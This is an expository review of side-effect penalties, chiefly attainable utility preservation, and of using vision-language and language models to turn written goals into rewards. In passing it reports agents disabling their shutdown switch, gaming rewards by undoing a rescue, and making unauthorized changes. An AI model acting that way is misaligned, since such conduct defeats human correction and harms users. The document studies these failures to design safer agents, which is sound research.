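# Pretrained vision-language and language models as a source of auxiliary goals for side-effect penalties

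## Side effects and penalties on what an agent can still achieve

In research on AI agents, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. The standard example is a household robot told to carry a box across a room, where a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot's instructions don't mention the vase, so it breaks the vase on the way and still earns its full reward for delivering the box.

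Side-effect penalties lower an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than it needs to. One such method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Researchers have usually taken those goals from random functions or from a small network trained for the purpose. Another proposal is to write the goals in ordinary language, such as "the vase is standing on the table", and have a model pretrained on images and text score how well each situation fits the sentence.

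### Why a list of forbidden outcomes fails

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box and may knock over a vase on the way. Giving the robot negative reward for knocking over the vase works for that one object, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls. A reward that counts only the position of the box gives zero value to everything else, so an agent that maximizes it will accept major damage for a tiny gain in speed. The designer therefore has to list every kind of damage to penalize, and write a new list for the next room. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) called this kind of specification "labor-intensive and brittle". *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites a robot vacuum in Florida that ran over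 animal feces and kept cleaning, which smeared the mess around the house, an outcome that a designer would be unlikely to have listed.

A better-designed list can cover many kinds of breakage with a few formulas. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every object in a simulated home a "health" value that falls under excessive force, extreme temperature or contact with liquid. But someone still has to set different thresholds for an egg and a frying pan, and the signal registers only physical damage, so it doesn't change when a robot puts the house keys in the wrong drawer.

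*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's common-sense knowledge does not guarantee common-sense behavior. The study put twelve current general-purpose models in control of a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. GPT-6 Astra judged 89% of the instructions risky when asked about them, but caused harm in 39% of episodes when it controlled the arm. Across all twelve models, about half of the harmful episodes contained no mention of the victim or the hazard. Unlike in the vase example, the task itself does the harm in these scenes and the only safe response is to refuse, so they measure something slightly different from side effects.

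Side effects themselves are also still common. In *RoboPRO* (2026), the best of three robot policies completed 61% of its simulated tasks in cluttered scenes, but only 48% without a collision. This measure is strict, since moving another object by more than a centimeter counts as a collision. Software agents cause side effects too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven language models worked on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made changes the user had not authorized. Most of those runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked the user. On unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

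If listing the bad changes is hopeless, the designer can try to penalize change itself. Amodei and colleagues considered two simple versions of this penalty. The first penalizes the distance between the present state and the initial one, which gives the agent a reason to resist changes from every other source, including people. The second avoids this problem by comparing the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but the size of a change still depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or constantly changing, depending on the description. AUP avoids this dependence by measuring a change through its effect on what the agent could go on to do.

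### Attainable utility preservation

The formula uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here where the robot, the box and the vase are. An action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state, and it leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. The reward $R(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for that step. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward expected if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the best policy from then on.

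An auxiliary goal is a goal that the agent never has to pursue and that serves only for measurement. Each one has its own reward function, the auxiliary reward, and hence its own action value $Q_i$. This is the goal's attainable value: what the agent could collect from here on if it took up that goal and pursued it as well as possible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty from these values, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, wrote it as an average over $n$ auxiliary goals:

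$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the no-op, the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is a weight the designer sets. The agent receives its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the average amount by which its action changes the attainable values, compared with doing nothing. In practice nobody knows the $Q_i$ exactly, so a learning algorithm estimates them.

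As a hypothetical example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let there be four auxiliary goals, one of which gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole. The attainable value of that goal is 10 while the vase stands and 0 once it breaks. If the other three goals have nothing to do with the vase, breaking it changes attainable value by an average of 2.5. Delivering the box gives a reward of 1, but going around the vase takes two extra steps, which discounts that reward to 0.81. With a penalty weight of 0.5, smashing through the vase yields 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the robot goes around. With a weight of 0.05, smashing through yields 0.875, which is more than 0.81, so the robot breaks the vase.

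Too large a weight can make the agent do nothing. Ordinary steps are penalized too (the sums above leave this out), because every move takes the agent nearer to some things and further from others. With a large enough weight, these small penalties exceed any reward the task offers, and the no-op, whose penalty is always zero, becomes the best choice. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli saw this in SafeLife, a grid game with fragile living patterns that the agent can disturb. At a weight of 0.5 the agent grew more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. By default, they raised the weight slowly from 0.001 to 0.1 during training so that the agent could learn its task first. The gridworlds of the 2019 paper, which used a rescaled penalty, had a sharper cutoff. Above a weight of 1 the agent never finished, because reaching its destination ended the episode and put every auxiliary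 goal out of reach.

The argument in *Conservative Agency* for penalizing effects on other goals starts from the fact that designers make mistakes in a reward and then correct them. A correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something the corrected task needs. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that involves its products. If the attainable values of different goals tend to fall together like this, preserving some of them will often preserve the value of the goal the designers meant but failed to write down. Turner and colleagues reported that even random auxiliary rewards gave a useful penalty in their small test environments.

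An auxiliary goal covers more events than an entry on a list of forbidden outcomes, because it penalizes each event in proportion to how much that event affects the agent's ability to achieve the goal. A ban on breaking a vase covers only breakage, while an auxiliary goal of keeping the vase on the table also penalizes a robot for shutting the vase in a cupboard the robot cannot open, or for burning out the arm that could have set the vase upright again.

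Actions that the agent can easily undo cost little, and Turner and colleagues proved a bound to this effect in 2020. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other, for certain, within $k$ steps. Then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in attainable value between them by more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

From the worse state, the agent can first move to the better one and then collect the same rewards, so it loses only the reward from the steps in between. With $\gamma$ at 0.996 and a return trip of four steps, the difference in value is at most about 4, out of a maximum of 250. A robot therefore receives only a small penalty for pushing a crate aside if it can push the crate back, but may receive a large one for wedging the crate in a corner. This matters more in a home than in a game because, as *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World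 Safety* (2026) points out, finishing or cancelling a task does not undo what the robot has already done. The bound keeps the penalty for reversible actions small under any auxiliary goals, but an irreversible action receives a large penalty only if some auxiliary goal depends on what the action destroyed.

The absolute value in the formula penalizes the agent for becoming more capable as well as less, which discourages it from disabling its off switch. If the designers are about to shut the agent down, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to pursue any goal, while disabling the switch keeps every goal within reach. Disabling the switch therefore raises the attainable values relative to the no-op, and a penalty on decreases alone would miss this increase. In the 2019 experiments, the variant that penalized only decreases did disable its switch.

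The formula as printed doesn't quite handle this case either, because $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ assumes that the agent waits one step and then follows the best policy, which would disable the switch on the next step. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the values of disabling the switch and waiting are $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which differ by 1. A comparison with an actual shutdown would give a difference of 250 at the discount factor in those experiments. Turner and colleagues repaired this by comparing "act, then wait several steps" with "wait throughout", and with that change the agent left the switch alone. A drawback of using the absolute value is that it also penalizes improvements, such as when a robot tidies a workshop and makes many goals easier to reach.

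At each step, AUP compares the effects of acting now with those of waiting now (the no-op). This avoids problems with two other baselines. A comparison with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. A comparison with a world in which the agent had never acted would lead a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. However, AUP's comparison assumes that waiting is harmless, which is false for a robot holding a heavy box or, in an example from the online essay *Attainable Utility Preservation*, for the driver of a moving car.

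AUP is defined in terms of the agent's own attainable values, so it protects people only indirectly, by preserving what the agent can do, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes. For example, a robot that steps easily over cables can still achieve just as much after leaving one stretched across a dark hallway, even though a person could trip on it.

### Pictures and sentences in one space

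Someone has to supply the auxiliary rewards that the formula uses. A robot with a camera receives the state as an image, and nobody can hand-write a function that turns its pixels into a score for "the vase is standing on the table". Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can provide such a function.

They work with embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a trained model represents an image or a text, and one can think of it as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows point in the same direction:

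$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows with the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows with opposite directions. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. If the model first scales every embedding to length 1, the denominator is 1 and the cosine similarity equals the dot product.

Comparing an image with a sentence makes sense only if both live in the same space, and contrastive training puts them there. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained a model called CLIP on them. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. At each training step the encoders processed a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the training procedure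 computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text in the batch. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones, of which there are more than a billion. For image $i$, with embeddings $u$ for images and $v$ for texts, all of length 1, the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

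This term is small when the image's own caption gets nearly all the probability among the captions in the batch. A matching term compares each text with the images in the batch, and the loss averages the two. The temperature $\tau$, learned along with the model's other parameters, sets how much a small difference in similarity changes the probabilities.

To match images with their captions, the encoders have to place a photograph of a vase near sentences about vases and away from sentences about tractors. They have to do this for whatever people write captions about, which is far more than any fixed set of labels covers. Radford and colleagues could then classify an image by writing the category names as text and picking the one closest to the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an earlier image classifier,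 without using any of the 1.28 million labeled examples used to train ResNet-50.

The training loss compares captions only with one another and does not fix what score a true sentence should get, which matters if the score is used as a reward. The differences between scores can also be small. Radford and colleagues let the multiplier $1/\tau$ rise as high as 100, and at that value a difference of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one caption about 150 times as probable as another.

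AUP requires only that an auxiliary reward give a number for each state, and a sentence and a camera image are enough to produce one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which builds an AUP-style term into a design for agents that accept correction, leaves the choice of auxiliary goals open and requires only that they be diverse. An advantage of written goals is that a person can read twenty sentences and notice that none of them concerns the cat, while nobody can inspect a random function that way. But written goals also seem to bring back the designer's list, with goals in place of prohibitions. This leaves the question of who or what should choose the auxiliary goals, and whether it matters that people can understand them.

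## How a written goal becomes a reward

AUP needs a numerical reward for each auxiliary goal in every state the agent reaches. Researchers have found three ways to get one from a sentence: compare the sentence with a camera image, compare it with a caption of what just happened, or ask a generative model whether it is true. They developed all three to reward an agent for carrying out a task, so in the experiments below the agent pursues the goal that the sentence describes. Under AUP, the agent would only measure how well it could achieve that goal.

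### Comparing an image with the goal

The cosine similarity between an image and a sentence can serve as a reward without any further training. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CLIP, at a time when most attempts first fine-tuned the model on data from the agent's own surroundings. If $l$ is the sentence, $\psi(s)$ the camera image of state $s$, and $f_L$ and $f_I$ CLIP's encoders for language and images, the reward is

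$$R(s) = \cos\left(f_L(l),\, f_I(\psi(s))\right)$$

The sentence needs encoding only once. During training, the program collects camera images as the agent acts, passes them through the image encoder in batches, and gives the scores to a standard learning algorithm in place of the environment's own reward.

One weakness of this score is that it responds to everything in the picture. An image of a kneeling robot and an image of a standing robot share the robot, the floor and the light, and a change in any of these can move the score as much as a change of pose. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene in its default state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling" the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, all of length 1, and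 let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The new reward is

$$R(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line nearest to $\mathbf{s}$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0 this is the plain cosine similarity again, because half the squared distance between two arrows of length 1 equals one minus their cosine similarity. A larger $\alpha$ shrinks the part of the distance that lies at right angles to the line. With $\alpha$ at 1, only the image's position along the line counts, and that position depends on the image only through the difference $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{b}$. Anything that makes the picture fit both sentences equally better, such as a clearer view of the robot, then cancels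 out.

Suppose a dim image of a kneeling robot has a similarity of 0.30 with the goal and 0.28 with the baseline, while a bright image of a standing robot has 0.31 and 0.33. Plain similarity gives the standing robot the higher reward. If the goal and baseline sentences have a similarity of 0.9, the full projection puts the kneeling image 60% of the way from baseline to goal and the standing image 40% of the way, so the kneeling robot gets the higher reward. Because the direction from baseline to goal may still miss something that matters, Rocamonde and colleagues treated $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. Most values between 0 and 1 gave a better reward than either extreme.

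They first tried the method on two textbook control problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and CLIP's score peaked when the pole stood upright. In MountainCar, the agent drives a car up a hill. The score peaked roughly where it should, near the top, but rose so unevenly along the way that no agent learned the task. The standard graphics are a few plain lines and shapes. When the researchers replaced them with a realistic mountain and car and added the projection, the score rose steadily along the slope. With most values of $\alpha$, agents then solved both problems every time.

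CartPole normally ends an episode when the pole falls, so an agent that receives any positive reward at each step will learn to keep the pole up, whatever the reward measures. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this early ending from their tests so that a useless reward would not look like a good one.

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses. The researchers described each pose with the first sentence they thought of and trained the agent for 10 million steps on plain cosine similarity, without the projection. One author then watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded in every episode for five poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, standing with raised arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of episodes for putting its hands on its hips, and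 in none for crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

Rocamonde and colleagues suggested two explanations for the failures. The simulated robot has round feet, so standing on one leg may be close to impossible. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not capture such a small difference in posture. Rewording the sentences, adjusting the training and using the projection brought no major improvement on these poses, and the projection made the results worse at higher values of $\alpha$.

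Success also depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original graphics, the trained robot knelt in only 36% of episodes. More realistic colors for the robot and the background raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. The robot's body and the sentence were the same in all three versions.

The size of the CLIP model mattered even more. With each of three smaller CLIP models the robot never learned to kneel, and with the largest public one it always did. The quality of the score changed much more gradually. Rocamonde and colleagues measured it by the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions. For a goal that a state either meets or fails, this distance is

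$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between CLIP's scores and a person's labels of "kneeling" or "not kneeling". It is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for scores that have nothing to do with the labels. The distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size, and somewhere between the two largest models this steady improvement became enough for the robot to learn. A designer therefore can't easily tell from the quality of a score whether an agent will be able to learn from it. The jump itself rests on one pose and two training runs per model.

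Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to remove most of these failures, but they expected that a sentence might still contain too little information about what the person wants. They therefore recommended independent monitoring of agents that learn from such rewards. They left open how reliable the scores would remain when an agent is trained hard to maximize them.

### One agent for thousands of goals

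Rocamonde and colleagues trained a new agent for every sentence. Finding the attainable values of twenty auxiliary goals this way would require training twenty agents. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained a single agent to pursue thousands of goals.

The agent's policy takes a camera image and a sentence describing the goal. The environment draws the goal from a training set at the start of each episode, and the sentence stays the same until the reward model detects success or time runs out. All goals share one network, so practice in walking up to a mug can also help with a sentence about a plate. Baumli and colleagues then tested the agent on sentences it had not seen in training. An action value can also take a sentence as input, which would let one network estimate the attainable values of many auxiliary goals.

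Baumli and colleagues compared the image with the goal and with a fixed set of other goals, then converted the similarities into probabilities with the same calculation that CLIP uses in training to compare captions. The agent received a reward of 1 if the goal's probability exceeded a threshold $\beta$, and 0 otherwise. They used this binary reward instead of the raw similarity.

Whether the agent receives a reward can depend on which other goals are in the set. Suppose the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.9, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the goal "lift the red mug", 0.27 with "lift the plate" and 0.25 with "lift the book". The probability of "lift the red mug" is 0.95, so the agent receives the reward. Adding "lift the red cup", with a similarity of 0.295, lowers that probability to 0.60, and the agent receives no reward even though the image and the goal are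 the same.

The calculation also divides a total probability of one among the sentences. This works for tasks that an agent does one at a time, but it works poorly for auxiliary goals, because many of them hold at once. "The vase is standing on the table" and "the door is closed" can both be true of the same room, yet their probabilities can't both exceed one half. Each auxiliary goal would need its own set of alternatives, such as "the vase is lying in pieces" for the first goal.

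Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated home, where they had to find objects, lift them or put them next to other objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where they had to open one of up to sixty apps. In both settings the true reward rose along with the CLIP reward during training. The CLIP reward stayed somewhat higher, but they never saw the true reward fall while the CLIP reward kept rising, at least within their training budget. When they increased the vision-language model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it judged recorded episodes more accurately and the agents trained with its rewards did better.

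On the phone, goals worded as descriptions, such as "Screenshot of [the app] on Android", worked clearly better than commands, such as "Open [the app]". Baumli and colleagues suspected that this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what is in a picture. If so, an auxiliary goal should describe a state, such as "the vase is standing on the table", rather than give a command, such as "keep the vase safe".

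### Comparing a caption with the goal

A second method describes what the agent did in words and compares that description with the written goal. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used this method in a system called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). The agent had no task at first and was meant to explore a world and learn useful skills, so a language model proposed goals and the agent earned a reward for achieving any of them. ELLM therefore automated the choice of goals as well as the scoring.

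Most of the experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. At each step, the program described what the agent could see and was carrying, listed the verbs the agent could use, and asked the language model Codex what to do next. Du and colleagues wanted suggestions that were varied, made sense to a person and fitted the current situation. They judged 64.9% of the suggestions to be sensible and achievable. Another 16.4% went against common sense, such as mining grass, and 13.6% didn't fit the situation, such as making a table without any wood. The remaining 5% were impossible under the game's rules.

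The figure of 64.9% is partly due to the prompt, in which Du and colleagues included seven example suggestions. Six of the ten sensible actions that earned the agent rewards were among those examples. With only two examples and longer instructions, the share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%. The agent still explored about as well, because it can't carry out most of the bad suggestions and so never earns a reward for them. Missing suggestions did more harm. For instance, Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent had no reward for learning to make one. A set of auxiliary goals with a similar gap would leave some side effects without a penalty.

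To decide whether the agent had done what the model suggested, ELLM compares the suggested goal $g$ with a caption $c$ of the agent's latest step. An encoder $E$, in this case a sentence-embedding model called SentenceBERT, turns both texts into embeddings, and the reward is

$$R(c,g) = \begin{cases}\cos\left(E(c),E(g)\right) & \text{if this exceeds } T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ keeps loosely related captions from earning a reward. When the language model suggests several goals, the agent receives the highest of their scores. It can earn each goal's reward only once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agent repeated a few easy goals and stopped exploring.

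ELLM's agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents that sought novelty for its own sake unlocked fewer than three, and an agent with a perfect list of goals and exact rewards unlocked nine.

In these runs the captions came straight from the game's internal records, so they were always right. A robot with a camera has no such records, so Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 human labels and 900 synthetic ones, and lowered the threshold to 0.5 because people describe the same event in different ways. The false negative rate then averaged 11%, but for chopping grass it was 100%. People had described that action by its result, with captions like "You collected a sapling from the ground", which weren't similar enough to "chop grass" to pass the threshold. False positives were more of a problem. An agent that chopped a tree was very likely to earn the reward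 for chopping grass as well. These errors were common between goals that share a word, and occurred even when the caption was correct.

ELLM still worked fairly well with this captioner, probably because exploration tolerates false positives. An agent rewarded for the wrong achievement has usually achieved something anyway. A side-effect penalty tolerates such errors less, because it has to detect whether one particular thing is still possible.

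In Du and colleagues' second test, a simulated robot had to tidy rooms. For each object and each place, they asked the language model whether the object belonged there, and they accepted the placement as a goal if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". This method rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong placements but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones, depending on the room. Some of the errors were matters of taste, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, which the people who made the answer key didn't consider correct.

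### Asking a generative model

Du and colleagues used such questions only to choose goals, but the third method also uses them for scoring. It relies on generative vision-language models, which take in text and images or video and respond with text. *SIMA 2* (2025), for instance, describes an agent that improves through practice in virtual worlds. Google's Gemini model proposes tasks that look achievable from the agent's current situation and then scores the agent's attempts.

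The most direct method is to have the model grade the attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) gave a model the instruction and a video of the robot's whole attempt, and had it answer with a whole number from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose five levels because agents in simulation learned more slowly from a model trained to answer only "success" or "failure".

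Lee and colleagues also trained their own grader. Collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not followed, or by cutting the video off early. They then trained a real robot arm with the grader's scores as the reward, which raised its success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, the arm reached only 10% and 45%, and with a person's judgments it reached 75% and 90%.

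A second version ignores the text that the model writes and uses the probability it assigns to a particular answer. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, gave a model the video up to time $t$ and a statement that the video shows a robot completing a certain task, and asked whether the statement is true. The reward is

$$r_t = \log p\left(\text{"True"} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{statement}\right)$$

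Their reason was that many models follow a video well but are bad at expressing progress as a number. They tested the method on 497 videos of successful attempts, where a good score should rise from beginning to end. When the open model Qwen3-VL-8B wrote its progress estimates as numbers, the correlation between their order and the true order of the frames was 0.32. When the same model's probability of "True" was used as the estimate instead, the correlation was 0.94.

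A score that only rose with time would also do well on this test, so Chen and colleagues paired 150 of the videos with instructions for other tasks. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, a drop in probability from about 19% to less than 1%, so the score depends on the instruction. Scoring the probability of the whole instruction instead of the single word "True" worked less well. They suspected that a model gives the word "apple" a high probability whenever an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

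This method is sensitive to details unrelated to the scene. Chen and colleagues found that wrapping the question in the usual chat format can make the scores much worse. They suspected this was why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which requires that format, did better with written numbers (0.57) than with probabilities (0.43) on another set of videos.

The same question works for a single image and a sentence describing a state, so a program could use it to check whether the vase is standing on the table. Because the model scores each sentence separately, any number of auxiliary goals can receive high scores at the same time.

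In the third version, the model compares two images. The program asks which of them is closer to the goal, collects many such answers, and trains a small network $r$ to agree with them. The network's scores determine how likely image $i$ is to win against image $j$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp r(s_i)}{\exp r(s_i) + \exp r(s_j)}$$

Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities match the model's answers. After that, $r$ can score any image without another question to the large model.

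### Which method is standard in 2026

The results with CLIP and ELLM come from an earlier stage of this research. In 2026, most new work on scoring a written goal uses generative models, either by fine-tuning them on robot videos or by asking them for comparisons. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same shift in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, from similarity scores to large vision-language models that estimate progress and completion. They think the score of a model without further training is "better understood as a semantic prior than as a calibrated progress reward". It indicates roughly whether a picture and a sentence belong together, but the number has no fixed meaning.

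Cosine similarity is used less now because it gives worse rewards on harder tasks. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on ten tasks in control problems, simulated robot manipulation and Minecraft. It first measured how often each model correctly picked which of two images was closer to the goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in about 82% of cases on average. CLIP was right in about 51%, hardly better than guessing, and in only 7% for opening a drawer.

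They then trained agents on the rewards. Agents with a CLIP reward balanced a pole, straightened a rope and scored at soccer every time, but they never carried a glass of water successfully and opened the drawer in only a third of the runs. Agents whose reward came from a generative model's comparisons succeeded at all six non-Minecraft tasks every time. In Minecraft, agents succeeded at hunting a cow 2% of the time with CLIP and 52% with the new method. The new method combines a score for each image with a score for the change between two images.

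This comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP because its accuracy figures come from a model about the size of the one that failed at kneeling in Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments, and a larger one might have done better. Several small open generative models in the same test, including Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, were close to guessing on most tasks, so being generative isn't enough either. Still, earlier evidence also favors having a model make comparisons. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Klissarov and colleagues that tested several ways of getting rewards from language models, including embedding similarity, program code and direct requests for a score. Rewards learned from a model's comparisons worked best, though they were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behavior.

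The other common approach is to fine-tune a generative model to produce rewards. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. For each frame of a video, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. It also predicts which of two videos shows the task done better. Liang and colleagues consider this training necessary because models without it often give noisy or inconsistent rewards.

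The evidence on that point conflicts. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used scores to decide which parts of a set of demonstrations a robot should imitate most closely. With scores from Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning, success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, while success at pulling a tissue out of a box rose from 8% to 95%. Scores from a fine-tuned model improved success on all four tasks in the study. However, *TOPReward*'s probability method, which uses no extra training, slightly outperformed Robometer at tracking a task's progress.

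Researchers still use cosine similarity, mainly as a starting point for improvement. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) start from this reward and adjust CLIP's image encoder during the agent's training so that, for example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left scores the same as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. They compared their method with the baseline-prompt projection of Rocamonde and colleagues.

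Nearly all of the 2026 models estimate progress, which suits auxiliary goals less well than tasks because it assumes that the robot begins with the goal unmet and works toward it. But the vase is already standing on the table when the robot comes in. Lee and colleagues' scale gives a 1 to a final state with no change relevant to the goal and a 5 to one that meets every requirement. If the vase stands untouched throughout the episode, the final state fits both descriptions. Asking whether the sentence is true avoids this problem, as does using the older cosine similarity.

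Generative models are also slower and more expensive to use. With cosine similarity, the image encoder processes each camera image once, and each additional sentence requires only a dot product. A generative model has to answer a separate question for each sentence, so twenty auxiliary goals would need twenty answers per state. Du and colleagues calculated that querying their language model once at every step would have added 27 hours to a run of 5 million steps and cost thousands of dollars. They avoided this by storing and reusing answers, which helps less when every camera image is slightly different. Zhang and colleagues also list slow replies among the main obstacles to using these models while a robot is acting.

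A small network trained on the large model's comparisons is fast enough, but its scores can drift. In *VLM-AR3L*, the network kept learning as the agent reached new kinds of states, and it gave the same recorded demonstration very different scores after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. An agent pursuing a task can partly adapt to a changing reward, but AUP would have to estimate attainable values from that reward, and those estimates would go out of date each time the scores changed.

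## How the score becomes a side-effect penalty

A pretrained model can score how well a camera image fits a sentence, but AUP needs the attainable value of each auxiliary goal. Getting from the score to that value takes several steps. Researchers have published each step separately, but no published experiment appears to test them together by using text-scored goals in AUP.

### From sentences to a penalty

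The designer, or a language model, first describes each goal as a state, such as "the vase is standing on the table" or "the door is closed". The pretrained model then scores camera images against each sentence, and those scores become the auxiliary rewards. When Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, they had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small encoder on pictures of the game screen. The encoder turned each picture into a single number, which was the auxiliary reward. With a text-scored goal, CLIP and a sentence would replace the encoder, and the rest of the AUP system would stay the same.

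The agent then has to learn the attainable values. Q-learning, a standard method, does this by trial and error. After each action $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm moves its estimate of $Q_i(s,a)$ toward

$$R_i(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The agent doesn't have to be pursuing goal $i$ for this to work, so one step of experience can update the estimates for every goal. In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues learned the values of 30 random goals at once this way.

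SafeLife has far too many states for a table of values, so Turner and colleagues trained a neural network on a million steps of play to estimate them. They then froze the network and trained the agent with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps. This approach suits a pretrained model with fixed weights, because its scores don't drift.

A million steps also means scoring up to a million images. *Reward-Zero* (2026), which uses CLIP similarities to reward simulated robots, reports about 5 milliseconds per image, against about 2 seconds for methods that first write a caption. Scoring a million images one at a time would take about an hour and a half at the first speed and about 23 days at the second.

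The agent needs experience of broken vases to learn that it can never earn the reward again once the vase is broken. AUP restrains only the trained policy, and Turner and colleagues warned that the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training. A household robot would therefore have to learn its attainable values in simulation or from recordings.

One network could learn the values for all the sentences if it took the sentence as an extra input. *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this for policies. It trained one agent on 256 written tasks by adding the embedding of the task's text to the agent's observations, and used a vision-language model to supply the rewards.

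SayCan, the system in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), comes closer to what AUP needs. It gives each of a robot's skills a short description, such as "pick up the can", and trains value functions that take the description as input. It uses these values to judge which skills the robot could carry out from its present situation. Policies that imitated demonstrations had higher success rates, but the researchers still needed the value functions from reinforcement learning to tell what was possible. AUP would instead use such values to compare what remains possible after an action with what remains possible after waiting.

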